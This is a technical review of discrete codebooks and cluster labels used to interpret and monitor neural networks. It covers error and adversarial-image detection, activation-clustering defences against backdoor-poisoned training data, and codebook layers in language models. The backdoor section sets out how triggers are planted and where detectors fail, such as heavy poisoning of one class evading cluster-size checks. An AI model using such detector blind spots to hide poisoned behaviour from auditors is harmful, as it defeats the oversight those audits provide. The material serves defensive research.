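The link between symbols and classes is a table of counts. N(s, c) is the number of times symbol s occurred in training regions of class c. Some symbols occurred with many classes, while others were nearly exclusive to one. The exclusive kind was rare in early layers and more common in late ones. To turn counts into probabilities, Lee and Vijayan apply the softmax function to each symbol's row:

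P(c | s) = exp(N(s, c)) / sum over all 78 classes k of exp(N(s, k))

They then average over the nine symbols of a region:

score(c) = [P(c | s₁) + P(c | s₂) + … + P(c | s₉)] / 9

The symbol-based prediction is the class with the highest score. On new images, its accuracy in ResNet18 was about 0.22 for layer 1 and about 0.8 for layer 4, compared with 0.013 for guessing among 78 classes. The symbols therefore keep a good deal of information about the class, even though each one stands for only three compressed numbers. These accuracies can't be fairly compared with the network's own, because the network classifies images into 1,000 classes. A second table, built from the network's answers instead of the true labels, also predicted the network's answers on new images.

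The *expected symbol score* (ESS) is this same average for one class chosen in advance. It is high if the region's symbols are those that usually occur with that class. In most of the tests, the chosen class is the one the layer 4 symbols predict.

The softmax step is questionable because it works on raw counts. If a symbol occurred 12 times with leopards, 9 times with jaguars and 3 times with lynxes, leopards account for half of its occurrences, but the softmax gives them a probability of about 0.95, since e¹² is about 20 times e⁹. Twice as many training images with the same proportions would double the counts and raise the probability above 0.99. For rare symbols, the probabilities are too low. A symbol that occurred once, with a leopard, gives leopards a probability of only 0.03, because the 77 classes with a count of zero each add e⁰ = 1 to the softmax's denominator.

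With counts this size or larger, nearly all of a symbol's probability goes to its most frequent class. The ESS is then close to the fraction of the nine positions whose symbol occurs most often with the chosen class, so it usually takes one of about ten values. Because the probabilities are exaggerated, an ESS of 0.95 does not mean that the answer has a 95% chance of being right. The exaggeration does not directly lower AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. But a symbol split 12 to 9 between leopards and jaguars counts almost as strongly for leopards as one that occurs only with leopards. Using each class's share of the symbol's counts would have kept that difference.

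### Wrong answers and unfamiliar objects

To detect wrong answers, Lee and Vijayan compared the layer 4 scores of regions that the network had classified correctly and incorrectly. Correct answers had higher scores in every network they tried, and combining the scores of all four layers gave similar AUROCs to using layer 4 alone. Since the chosen class here is the one best supported by the layer 4 symbols, the score measures how well the nine positions agree. A half-hidden or ambiguous object would lower that agreement and also make a mistake more likely. The score is therefore a kind of confidence measure, and the network's output probabilities already provide one without extra computation.

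The test for unfamiliar objects measures agreement between layers. Lee and Vijayan reasoned that training coordinates the layers for familiar objects, and that this coordination should break down for unfamiliar ones. They used 18 classes from NINCO, a collection of photographs chosen because they show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each region, the program uses the layer 4 symbols to find the most probable of the 78 classes, which is always wrong. It then calculates the ESS of that class in layers 1, 2 and 3. If a picture's layer 4 symbols make ladybug the most probable class, but its symbols in the earlier layers seldom occur with ladybugs, the three scores are low.

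The scores separated familiar from unfamiliar objects in all six networks. Lee and Vijayan present the AUROCs only in a chart, without exact values, on an axis marked from 0.65 to 0.95. Part of the separation could come from how they located the objects. The two-step check with five crops favours familiar objects that the network recognises consistently. For the NINCO images, they instead gave the segmentation model the object's true name and used the box it returned.

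A deployed system would not have that name and could search only for the class the network predicted, which is absent from an unfamiliar image. The segmentation model might then find no box, or a box that fails the five-crop check. Either result would be a useful warning, but it would come before any clustering, and the published test doesn't show what the symbols would add.

Unfamiliar objects still produce informative symbols, because objects of the same new class tend to share them. Lee and Vijayan split the NINCO symbols into two random halves, built a new count table from one half, and used it to predict the classes of the other. Over 100 random splits, the accuracy was about 40% to 50%, against 6% for guessing among 18 classes. They suggest using such tables as a stopgap until someone retrains the network. An alarm that relied on new objects producing random symbols would miss them,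 but the comparison between layers can still work.

### Manipulated images and the network's own decision

Lee and Vijayan manipulated images with AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, changing each pixel value by at most 0.03. They first calculated the ESS as before, for the class that the layer 4 symbols favoured, and combined the scores of all four layers. The AUROC was close to 0.5, meaning that the combined score distinguished manipulated images from clean ones about as well as chance.

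They then calculated the same score using the class in the network's final answer instead of the class favoured by the symbols. This "decision-based" score was much lower for manipulated images than for normal ones in all six networks. The layer 4 symbols still predicted the original class of most manipulated images, although the network's accuracy had collapsed. For example, a manipulated photograph of an ambulance might have symbols that usually occur with ambulances, while the network's answer is "cradle".

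That contrast places the visible failure between layer 4 and the output. If the attack had moved the layer 4 activations into the clusters typical of cradles, the symbols would match the wrong answer and both scores would look normal. After layer 4, ResNet18 only averages the activations over all positions in the image and uses a single linear layer to turn the average into class scores.

But the attack must have changed the layer 4 activations in a way that the symbols do not capture, because the output depends on nothing else. A linear layer can turn many small changes into a large one. Suppose the weights for "ambulance" and "cradle" differ by 0.1 on each of the 512 channels. Moving every channel by 0.05 in whichever direction favors the wrong class shifts the gap between the two scores by 512 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2.56, which is enough to reverse a modest lead. An activation that moves this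 little on each channel can easily stay in the same cluster.

The symbols describe only the object's region, but the final layer uses the whole image, so an attack could also change the answer through background activations that have no symbol. When Lee and Vijayan gave ResNet18 only the regions, its accuracy was 85% of its accuracy on full photographs, so it gets some help from the background.

Discarding information helped in this test because converting an activation to a symbol removes small changes, so the symbol still roughly reflects the activation before the attack. But this method also produces false positives. If the layer 4 symbols match the network's answers on clean images about as often as they match the labels, treating every mismatch as an error would flag roughly one clean region in five. A lower cutoff on the ESS would flag fewer clean regions, but also fewer manipulated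 ones.

The experiment was easier than real use for two reasons. Lee and Vijayan used the clean images' labels to locate the objects, so the attack could not misdirect the segmentation model. They also had to leave out images where the network's answer was not one of the 78 classes, because the count table has no column for other answers. This left 4,002 normal and 1,161 manipulated regions for ResNet18, and 4,419 and 549 for a vision transformer. In addition, AutoAttack targets only the final answer, whereas an attacker who knew about the symbols could try to change them as well.

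Lee and Vijayan say they were looking for evidence that such symbols exist and for possible uses, not surveying methods. Their results suggest that cluster labels carry information about all three faults, and the most distinctive result is the mismatch between the labels and the network's decision. Lee and Vijayan do not compare the ESS with other detectors, or with the continuous activations from which the symbols come, so their results do not show that these symbols are preferable to a simpler alarm.

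### Finding poisoned training data

Clusters can also reveal a mismatch between an activation and a *training* label. In a backdoor attack, someone adds images with a secret mark, the trigger, to the training data and gives them a false label. A stop sign with a yellow note on it might have the label "speed limit". The trained network works normally on images without the trigger, so ordinary accuracy tests don't detect the attack.

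Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the network labels a real speed limit sign by the features of its class, but labels a poisoned one by the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. The team trained the network on the suspect data and recorded the last hidden layer's activations for every training image. For each class, they reduced the activations to ten dimensions and used k-means to split them into two clusters.

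K-means always produces two clusters, whether or not anyone has poisoned the class, so the harder task is to decide whether a cluster is suspicious. Chen and colleagues propose three tests, the most direct of which is to retrain the network without the cluster and then classify the images in it. If l images receive their given label and p receive the most common other class, l/p below 1 suggests poison. A faster test flags a cluster that is much smaller than the other, because clean classes tend to split more evenly.

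The last test uses the silhouette score. An activation's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the other cluster. A high average score across activations means that the two clusters are well separated, which may indicate poisoned data.

With 10% of the data poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Accuracy was 100% for traffic signs and for film reviews to which Chen and colleagues had added the signature "travelerthehorse". Of the three tests, retraining worked best, with l/p at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. Silhouette scores overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones.

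An auditor can also look at what a suspicious cluster contains to confirm the fault and work out the correct label, which is an advantage over a bare anomaly score. A mosaic of one cluster's images showed stop signs with notes on them among the supposed speed limit signs. In the smaller cluster of negative reviews, the most common words included "good", "fun" and the signature.

Later results are less favourable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean activations separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that silhouette scores could not distinguish clean sets of images from sets that included backdoor samples, and many clean sets even scored higher. That was a different task, however,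 because those networks' weaknesses came from ordinary training rather than from images an attacker had planted.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, exposed a problem with using cluster size to decide what to flag. His program flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class, so that it doesn't flag every clean class. He added a small bright square to images in CIFAR-10 and in a set of chest X-rays, and ran each setting five times. The third column below follows from the size of each target class, and the last column gives the AUROC of spectral signatures, an older continuous method.

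| Images | Share of training set poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | Poisoned images caught by clustering | AUROC of spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 99.6% | 0.986 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.8% | 0.940 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% | 0.545 |

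In the last row, the backdoor worked on 97.2% of test images, but the program flagged nothing in any run. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the data, so if an attacker poisons another tenth and gives it a single label, half the images with that label are poisoned. If the clusters match the two groups, neither is small enough to flag. Tamang treats this as only a likely explanation because he did not inspect the clusters. By the same calculation, the method would start to fail once an attacker poisoned about 5.4% of the training set, only slightly more than in the row above.

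The spectral method fails there too. Tamang doesn't explain why, but the reason may be geometric. The method finds the direction along which a class's activations vary most and scores each image by its squared distance from the class average in that direction. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the clean and poisoned groups lie a distance D apart, the clean group is εD from the average and the poisoned group is (1 − ε)D from it. At ε = 0.5 these distances are equal, so the scores don't separate the groups.

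The program also flagged images in clean data. In two of the five CIFAR-10 runs without poison, it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, and in the other three it flagged none. Tamang could not explain the difference, but a single clean class may have split into two clusters, the smaller of which fell under the 35% limit. Each class has 5,000 images, so the flagged images would be 34.6% and 30.0% of one class. Chen and colleagues had already seen clean classes of digits split 70 to 30. A lower limit would prevent such false alarms but miss heavier poisoning. The slower retraining test avoids this trade-off because it does not depend on the size of the cluster.

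Activation clustering remains in use despite these weaknesses. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it in federated learning, where participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and treats an image as suspicious if either clustering or spectral signatures flag it. Using both methods catches poisoned images that one of them misses, but it also combines their false alarms. The combination helps little when half of a class is poisoned, because both methods then fail on the same images.

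## Networks retrained to compute through a codebook

Lee and Vijayan's manipulated photographs changed ResNet18's answers, but its layer 4 symbols mostly still indicated the right class. The answers and symbols could disagree because ResNet18 computes with the original activations, not the symbols. Another approach is to build the symbols into the network by letting a layer pass on only entries from a codebook, then retrain the network to work under this restriction.

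### A codebook as a layer

The technique comes from autoencoders, networks that compress an input and rebuild it. In the version with vector quantisation, described in *Generative Models* (2026), an encoder turns the input into a vector, the closest entry in a learned codebook replaces that vector, and a decoder rebuilds the input from the entry alone. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman added the same kind of replacement step to language models, in the first broad test of the idea on transformers.

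Their layer compares an activation a with every code in the codebook by cosine similarity, selects the k most similar codes, and replaces the activation with their sum:

output = sum of cᵢ over the k codes with the largest (a · cᵢ) / (|a| |cᵢ|)

Suppose the codebook holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the activation is (3, 2). Their cosine similarities to the activation are 0.83, 0.55 and 0.998. With k = 1 the layer outputs (0.8, 0.6), and with k = 2 it outputs (0.8, 0.6) + (1, 0) = (1.8, 0.6). An activation of (0.3, 0.2) gives the same outputs because cosine similarity ignores length, so a code is either present or absent and has no strength.

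Tamkin and colleagues place these layers after a transformer's attention heads and MLP blocks. Each head or block can have its own codebook, which acts on the head's or block's output before it enters the residual stream.

### Training through a step with no slope

Networks learn by calculating how a small change in each number would affect the loss. Changing the activation in the example from (3, 2) to (3, 2.01) still selects the same code, so the output doesn't change. A larger change can select another code and make the output jump. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, which would leave the layers before the codebook with nothing to learn from.

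The usual remedy is the *straight-through estimator*. When the network processes a text, the layer replaces the activation with its codes. Backpropagation then treats the layer as if it had passed the activation through unchanged, so the gradient at the layer's output is also applied to the activation. Among the codes, only the selected ones receive a gradient. The estimator only approximates the true gradient, but Tamkin and colleagues used it to train networks of up to 24 layers with codebooks in every layer.

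They also add a second term to the loss:

L = L(next token) + λ × MSE(C(x), stop-gradient(x)), with λ = 1

Here x is the activation, C(x) is the sum of codes that replaces it, and MSE is the mean squared error between them. Without this term, a selection rule that ignores length lets the codes grow without limit, which makes training unstable. "Stop-gradient" means that the term moves the codes towards the activation without moving the activation. Tamkin and colleagues found this restriction important for preserving the network's abilities.

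Training starts from an already trained network and adjusts all its weights along with the codes. In the largest model, next-token accuracy was about 46% after this full training. It was 31% when the network was frozen and only the codebooks were trained on the next-token loss, and 28% when the codebooks were trained only to reconstruct the activations. Much of the method's success therefore comes from the network adapting to its codes, which cannot happen when a codebook is fitted to a frozen model, as in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026).

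### How much a code can carry

A choice of one code out of 10,000 carries at most log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. A vector of 128 numbers stored at 4 bits each carries up to 512. For k codes out of C, the limit is the logarithm of the number of possible selections:

capacity = log₂ (C choose k)

Choosing 8 codes from a codebook of 10,000 can convey at most 91 bits, and choosing 100 can convey at most 804. Training often leaves much of a codebook unused. In one small model with 10,000 codes per codebook, the number ever active on test data ranged from 11 to 3,071. Starting with fewer codes still gave worse accuracy, so the extra codes seem to help during training.

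### A test with known states

To check whether codes correspond to anything, Tamkin and colleagues needed data whose hidden structure they knew. They built a finite-state machine with 100 states, named 00 to 99, each with ten equally likely successors, and trained four-layer transformers to predict its output one digit at a time. The networks' MLP outputs have 128 numbers, so the 686 combinations of a state and the next digit cannot each have their own neuron.

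The capacities in this table are calculated with the formula above. The last column gives the share of transitions in generated sequences that the machine allows. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Codebooks on | Codes selected (k) | Codebook size | Capacity in bits | Loss | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 1.179 | 96.77% |
| Attention | 1 | 2,000 | 11 | 1.18 | 96.39% |
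| Attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 13 | 1.269 | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 39 | 1.204 | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 184 | 1.183 | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 1,112 | 1.178 | 95.82% |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the model in the third row, which has the tightest restriction and by far the worst performance. Its loss understates how much worse it is. Each state has ten equally likely successors, each written as two digits, so the lowest possible loss is about (ln 10) / 2 = 1.15. All the models come close to that, yet more than a third of the third-row model's transitions are invalid. The model in the last row nearly matches the original, but its MLP codebooks can carry more than twice the 512 bits of a vector stored at 4 bits per number, so its discrete codes don't restrict information much.

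The codes in the analysed model are easy to interpret. In the last three MLP layers, many fire only on the second digit of a particular state. Code 2543 in one of these layers, for example, fires on the 0 of state 40. Such codes detected their states with an average precision of 97.1%. Tamkin and colleagues also picked the best single neuron for each state, using a cutoff that matched the code's recall, and these neurons had an average precision of 70.5%.

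Some codes fire for several states, more often in later layers. States that share a code tend to have similar successors. Early codes record which state the network has read, while later codes increasingly group states by what the network will predict next. An auditor who named a late code after the first state that triggered it would therefore misinterpret the code.

High precision shows only that a code accompanies a state, so Tamkin and colleagues also intervened. They replaced the code for the current state with the code for another, let the network continue, and compared its next prediction with the one it makes in the other state. Across 500 random pairs of states, swapping the codes in the MLP layers moved the prediction almost entirely to that of the other state. Swapping codes that stand for a state plus a digit made the two predictions nearly identical. These codes control the output,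 but changing a single MLP layer, or all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. The network therefore stores the state in several places, and an auditor who watches or edits one layer reaches only part of it.

### Language models and the price of codes

Real text has no list of true states to check against. Tamkin and colleagues retrained a one-layer model on children's stories and a 24-layer, 410-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles. The accuracies below are for next-token prediction on Wikipedia text.

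| Model | Codes selected (k) | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | – | 50.52% |
| 410M, codebooks on attention heads | 8 | 46.68% |
| 410M, codebooks on attention heads | 64 | 48.44% |
| 410M, codebooks on MLP blocks | 100 | 42.47% |
| 410M, MLP output split into 16 parts | 64 per part | 48.46% |
| 160M, no codebooks | – | 46.75% |

Later experiments use the model with eight codes per attention head. It has 410 million parameters but is only about as accurate as an ordinary model with 160 million, so the codebooks cancel the benefit of its larger size. Codebooks also slow the 410M model's text generation by 69%, or by 52% with a fast search algorithm.

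As with the finite-state machine, the more accurate versions are much less restrictive. Tamkin and colleagues compare their codebooks with a vector of 1,024 numbers, the width of the residual stream, but each of the model's 16 heads outputs only 64 numbers. At 4 bits each, those numbers carry 256 bits, so selecting eight codes, which allows 91 bits, still restricts the output. Selecting 64 codes out of 10,000 allows 554 bits, more than the 512 bits that the 64 numbers would carry at 8 bits each.

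Many codes in these models have recognisable triggers. One fires on months after a preposition, and another on names that begin with B. Tamkin and colleagues wrote text-search patterns for a set of such features and found that codes matched them with over 30% higher average precision than the best neurons. They acknowledge that this comparison may favour the codes, because they chose the features from codes that seemed to make sense. A code can also fire near the relevant word instead of on it, as when a code for fighting fired on "the" but not on the adjacent word "quarrel". Most codes in the one-layer model had an interpretation that a person could understand, but many in the larger model did not.

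Forcing a code on can also change the topic the model writes about. Without intervention, 7.5% of the Wikipedia model's texts were about football, judged by whether they contained a word such as "goal" or "league". Turning on 18 football codes across eight heads raised this to 47.5%. When Tamkin and colleagues instead replaced all the codes in each of those heads with a single football code, it reached 95%. Judging by the percentages, each condition had about 40 texts. The team did not look for codes that accompany false statements, harmful output or other faults.

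### What the codes record and what goes around them

In a sparse autoencoder, a feature with a strength of 0.02 may still affect the network's output, and an auditor who ignores weak features could miss it. A codebook layer has no weak features, because an unselected code contributes exactly zero and a selected code always contributes the same vector. If two inputs select the same codes at an attention head, the rest of the network therefore receives the same vector from that head.

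Small changes to an activation therefore do not affect the codebook layer's output unless they change which codes are selected. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports this effect in image autoencoders, where gradual changes to the compressed vector left the selected codebook entry the same and barely affected the output. Testing what such a network relies on requires swapping whole codes, as Tamkin and colleagues did. An attacker would likewise have to change a selected code to affect the layer's output, and that change would appear in the record. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that this could help explain or resist manipulated images, but they tested only language models and the finite-state machine.

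In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu calls a symbol sequence a complete record of what passed through a discrete bottleneck. Liu's bottleneck is between a model and the program that interprets it, so the record covers what the interpreter received, not what the model used. Tamkin and colleagues put their bottlenecks inside the model, which makes the record far more useful, but the residual stream doesn't pass through them. Each layer reads the whole stream, not just the latest codes, so information that one layer's codes leave out can still reach later layers. In the models with codebooks only on attention, the MLP outputs also enter the stream as continuous vectors.

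In principle, an auditor could still account for everything in an attention-only model. Since only attention moves information between tokens, the current token and all the codes selected for it determine the rest of the computation at that position. However, the 410M model selects 24 layers × 16 heads × 8 codes = 3,072 codes per token, and the same combination will rarely recur. An auditor who wants a readable record has to pick out a few codes, and then has no guarantee that the omitted codes don't matter.

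Bypasses also occur in image classifiers that predict named concepts before giving an answer. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) assigned each image to the class whose on/off list of concepts was closest to the list the model produced. This rule approximated the model's predictions well, but the model was more accurate, so the listed concepts did not fully determine its answers. *Safe Transformer* (2026) proposes a bottleneck with one bit that training ties to safety. A person can read the bit as the model's judgement of a request, or set it to change the response. Other codes, without assigned meanings, carry the information needed to write the text. The design alone does not prevent those codes from also carrying information about harm, so the bit needs testing like any other detector.

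Retraining also changes the network, which Tamkin and colleagues list as a drawback compared with methods that leave it frozen. Retraining may remove a fault that the original had or introduce a new one. The codes are therefore good evidence about a deployed system only if the deployed version is the one with codebooks, and its developer would have to accept the lower accuracy and speed.

### Models that predict discrete concepts

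*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used codebooks in much larger language models, this time to improve performance. Its model, ConceptLM, predicts upcoming "concepts" as well as the next token. Each concept is the average of the activations of four consecutive tokens, regardless of where words or phrases begin and end, so it need not match any category a person could name.

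The model splits this average into segments and gives each segment a codebook of 64 entries. A separate module reads the earlier averages and predicts the next one by assigning a weight to every entry. The weighted sum of the entries then joins the token activations, which the remaining layers use to predict the next token. Training adds two losses to the usual next-token loss. One measures the error in the predicted concept, and the other pulls each codebook's closest entry towards the true segment.

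The approach gave modest gains. Average accuracy on nine tasks rose from 43.9% to 45.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. When Liu and colleagues added the module to an existing 8-billion-parameter model and continued training it, the average on four tasks was 47.6, compared with 47.5 without the module.

The successor, NCP-ArchPreview, has 8.9 billion parameters and 32 codebooks of 128 entries each. According to the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), it reached the final first-stage loss of OLMo-3-7B, the model it builds on, with 51.3% of the training tokens. Its average benchmark score was 2.45 points higher than OLMo-3-7B's after the first stage and 0.59 points higher after the second. Some of this improvement comes from its extra layers. In a shorter training run, an ordinary model enlarged to the same size did about as well, though it used more computation.

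Updating only the codebooks and their prediction heads (17 million parameters) raised the average score on two mathematics tests from 30.56 to 34.83. The predicted concepts also helped a small drafting model that proposes several tokens at a time for the main model to check. The main model accepted 4.17% more tokens per round on average.

None of this makes the models easier to inspect, because neither computes through discrete codes the way Tamkin and colleagues' networks do. Both compute with a sum of codebook entries with continuous weights, and use the closest entry only to adjust the codebook during training. NCP-ArchPreview splits a 4,096-dimensional vector into 32 segments of 128 dimensions, each with a codebook of 128 entries. Each segment's weights must add up to 1, so 127 of them can vary freely, or 4,064 across the whole vector. The token activations also continue past the concept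 module on their own path. The network could therefore respond to differences that a log of the closest entries leaves out, which is the same weakness that cluster labels have.

Neither team reports testing what individual entries mean, whether swapping them changes the output predictably, or whether any of them appear when the network makes errors. Nobody else appears to have published such a test. Liu and colleagues report that nearly all their codebook entries are in use, whereas Tamkin and colleagues' small model had many dead codes. This shows that little of the codebooks' capacity is wasted, but an entry can be used constantly and still stand for many unrelated things.

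*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) comes closer to a codebook designed for people to read. It compresses written reasoning into discrete codes, which a language model uses as tokens, and trains a decoder to turn the codes back into the original text, so a person can read a translation of each sequence. The model's answer may not depend on the codes in the way the translation suggests, but swapping codes could help to check this.

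## Codebooks fitted to an unchanged network

Few developers will retrain a working system so that auditors can read it. Auditors can instead leave the network as it is, record its activations on a large set of texts or images, and train a codebook to describe the recordings. The symbols then describe the system people use, but the network's answers may not depend on the distinctions the symbols capture.

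### A cheaper replacement for clustering

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* describes VQLC, a method that trains an autoencoder with vector quantisation on activations from the last layer of a language model. The autoencoder represents each activation with one of 400 codes. After training, VQLC processes the training texts again and lists the words whose activations received each code, so that a person can interpret the codes. In news articles, the list for one code included "Everton", "Arsenal" and "Chelsea", and the list for another included "clinical", "cancer" and "vaccine".

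Earlier work found such groups by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar groups and needs the distance between every pair of activations. For 200,000 activations, that means about 20 billion distances, or 160 GB at 8 bytes each. In a test on film reviews, this method used 229 GB for 200,000 activations and failed on larger sets. VQLC processed 500,000 in about nine minutes and used only 2.5 GB, because it works in small batches. K-means took seven minutes but used 17.5 GB. A batched version of k-means would probably remove most of that difference in memory.

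The gain in quality is less clear. One measure is how much the model's confidence changes when a code's direction is removed from the activation that determines its answer. This was tested on four models and three tasks: judging film reviews, spotting toxic comments and sorting news by topic. Removing VQLC's directions caused the largest change in seven of the 12 combinations, with the clearest lead on Llama. On toxic comments, Llama's confidence changed by 0.123 with VQLC, 0.080 with hierarchical clustering and 0.050 with k-means. On BERT and RoBERTa, which are older and smaller, VQLC was always within 0.02 of the better clustering method.

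VQLC also had a larger effect than the strongest single feature of a sparse autoencoder. On film reviews, for example, VQLC changed a Qwen model's confidence by 0.296, compared with 0.058 for the feature. This comparison favours VQLC because it learned its codes from each task's training texts, whereas the autoencoder was pretrained. Directly switching off the autoencoder's five strongest features had a larger effect than VQLC in two of six comparisons.

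### Codes that predict a later layer

A code trained only to reconstruct one layer may describe information that is just passing through on the residual stream. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, therefore train their codes to predict a later layer. Their system, CLVQ-VAE, has 400 codes and predicts layer 12 activations from layer 8 in BERT and RoBERTa, layer 32 from layer 28 in Llama-2-7B, and layer 36 from layer 32 in Qwen2.5-3B. A later safeguard for text generation builds on this system.

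The encoder mixes each activation x with a transformed copy:

z = (1 − α)x + α × LN(Wx + b)

Training determines W, b and α, and LN is a standard rescaling step. The mixing weight α cannot exceed 0.5, which limits how far the encoder can move an activation.

K-means clustering of the recorded activations supplies the starting codes. During training, the program doesn't always pick the code closest to z. It finds the five closest and draws one at random, with probabilities proportional to

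exp(−d / τ)

where d is the squared distance from z to the code and τ, the temperature, is 1. If there were only three candidates, at squared distances of 2, 3 and 4, the program would pick them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

The codes then move towards the activations they stand for. For each code, the program keeps a running count N and a running sum m, and updates them after every batch:

N ← 0.99N + 0.01 × (number of activations assigned to the code)

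m ← 0.99m + 0.01 × (sum of those activations)

code = m / N

Each code is a weighted average of the activations assigned to it, with recent ones counting most. Finally, a decoder (a six-layer transformer) predicts the later layer's activations from the codes for the whole text.

### Codebook collapse

Training a codebook often ends in *codebook collapse*, in which a few codes take nearly all the activations and the rest fall out of use. An auditor who expected 400 symbols may then have only a handful, too few to separate sound cases from faulty ones. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, use two measures to detect this. Utilisation is the share of codes that receive at least one activation. Perplexity also takes account of how evenly the codes share the work:

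perplexity = exp(−sum over codes of p ln p)

Here p is the share of activations that a code receives. If four codes receive a quarter each, the perplexity is 4. If one receives 97% and the other three receive 1% each, utilisation is still 100%, but the perplexity is 1.18.

Fang and colleagues trace collapse to a mismatch between where the codes and the activations lie. They simulated this by scattering codes over one disc and activations over another of the same size. With the discs far apart, only 2% of the codes received any activations. As the discs moved together, the share rose to 100%.

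Training can create such a mismatch even when the codes start in the right place. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) explains that every adjustment to the encoder shifts all the encoded activations, but only the codes selected in that step move to follow them. A code that is not selected can lose its activations to a neighbour and never receive another update. Moving averages do not prevent this, because when a code receives no activations, N and m both shrink by 1% and m / N stays the same. K-means centres are a stable solution only if the encoder stays fixed.

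CLVQ-VAE leaves the language model frozen but trains its own encoder, so it faces this problem too. Garg and colleagues measured perplexity for several settings of α, using RoBERTa and film reviews:

| Mixing weight α | Perplexity at the start | After 10 epochs | At the end | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 238.1 | 237.3 | 237.2 | 0.045 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 180.9 | 232.3 | 230.8 | 0.040 |
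| Learned, up to 0.5 | 1.97 | 198.5 | 210.6 | 0.033 |
| Learned, up to 1 | 1.86 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 0.033 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 147.5 | 0.032 |

With α at 0, the encoder changes nothing and the k-means centres fit from the start, but the decoder predicts the later layer less well. The version that Garg and colleagues adopted begins with an α of about 0.28. This pulls the activations away from the k-means centres, and the codebook starts almost completely collapsed. It recovers within ten epochs (passes through the training data). Without the cap of 0.5, recovery is much slower and less complete.

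Sampling among the five closest codes made little difference. Perplexity was 210.6 with sampling and 207.1 when the program always took the closest code. This may be because squared distances between vectors of 768 numbers can be large. If the squared distances were 20, 30 and 40, for example, the sampling rule would pick the closest code 99.995% of the time.

VQLC spreads out its starting codes by choosing each one as the encoded activation farthest from those already chosen. If a code goes unused for 100 training steps, VQLC can move it to an activation that the codebook represents poorly. Moving unused codes raised the change in confidence only from 0.714 to 0.729 for RoBERTa on news articles.

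### Removing a code's direction

To test whether the codes matter, Garg and colleagues find the word that contributed most to the model's prediction and look up its code c. They then remove that code's direction from x, the activation that represents the whole text:

x′ = x − (x · c / |c|²) c

A probe trained to predict the correct label from unedited activations is given the edited activation x′. The more its accuracy falls, the more the removed direction mattered to the probe. As controls, Garg and colleagues removed either a random direction or codes that were in use for other words. The last column below gives the result for a codebook trained to rebuild layer 8 (or 28 or 32) instead of predicting a later layer. All figures are the probe's accuracy.

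| Model | Task | Nothing removed | Random direction | Other codes | The word's code | The word's code, single-layer codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Films | 87.8% | 81.9% | 62.0% | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| RoBERTa | Toxicity | 91.2% | 91.2% | 88.9% | 61.3% | 90.2% |
| RoBERTa | News | 72.8% | 68.8% | 28.6% | 9.9% | 10.1% |
| BERT | Films | 82.5% | 82.4% | 77.6% | 53.1% | 76.2% |
| BERT | Toxicity | 90.0% | 90.0% | 86.1% | 73.7% | 80.8% |
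| BERT | News | 74.6% | 74.3% | 73.7% | 64.9% | 67.1% |
| Llama | Films | 90.5% | 90.4% | – | 78.5% | 80.3% |
| Llama | Toxicity | 84.3% | 84.1% | – | 79.3% | 76.2% |
| Llama | News | 89.0% | 89.0% | – | 87.6% | 87.4% |
| Qwen | Films | 87.3% | 87.5% | 70.6% | 61.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen | Toxicity | 83.1% | 83.6% | 65.2% | 58.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen | News | 88.8% | 88.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% | 71.6% |

The headline result is in the first row, where accuracy fell by 93.2% of its original value. The single-layer codebook caused a fall of 92.8%, so predicting a later layer added almost nothing there. Predicting a later layer made a clear difference for RoBERTa on toxic comments and for BERT on films and toxic comments. For Llama, the largest of the four models, accuracy fell by only 13.3% on films and 1.6% on news. Garg and colleagues also tested clustering and two sparse autoencoders. Of the five methods,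 CLVQ-VAE had the largest effect in five of the 12 combinations.

An accuracy of 5.9% on a two-class task is far below chance. If the edit had erased the information about sentiment, the probe would be right about half the time, and accuracy would have fallen by about 43%. Because the probe is wrong 94% of the time, its input must still contain that information, but with the sign reversed. Flipping every answer would give a higher accuracy than the probe had before the edit.

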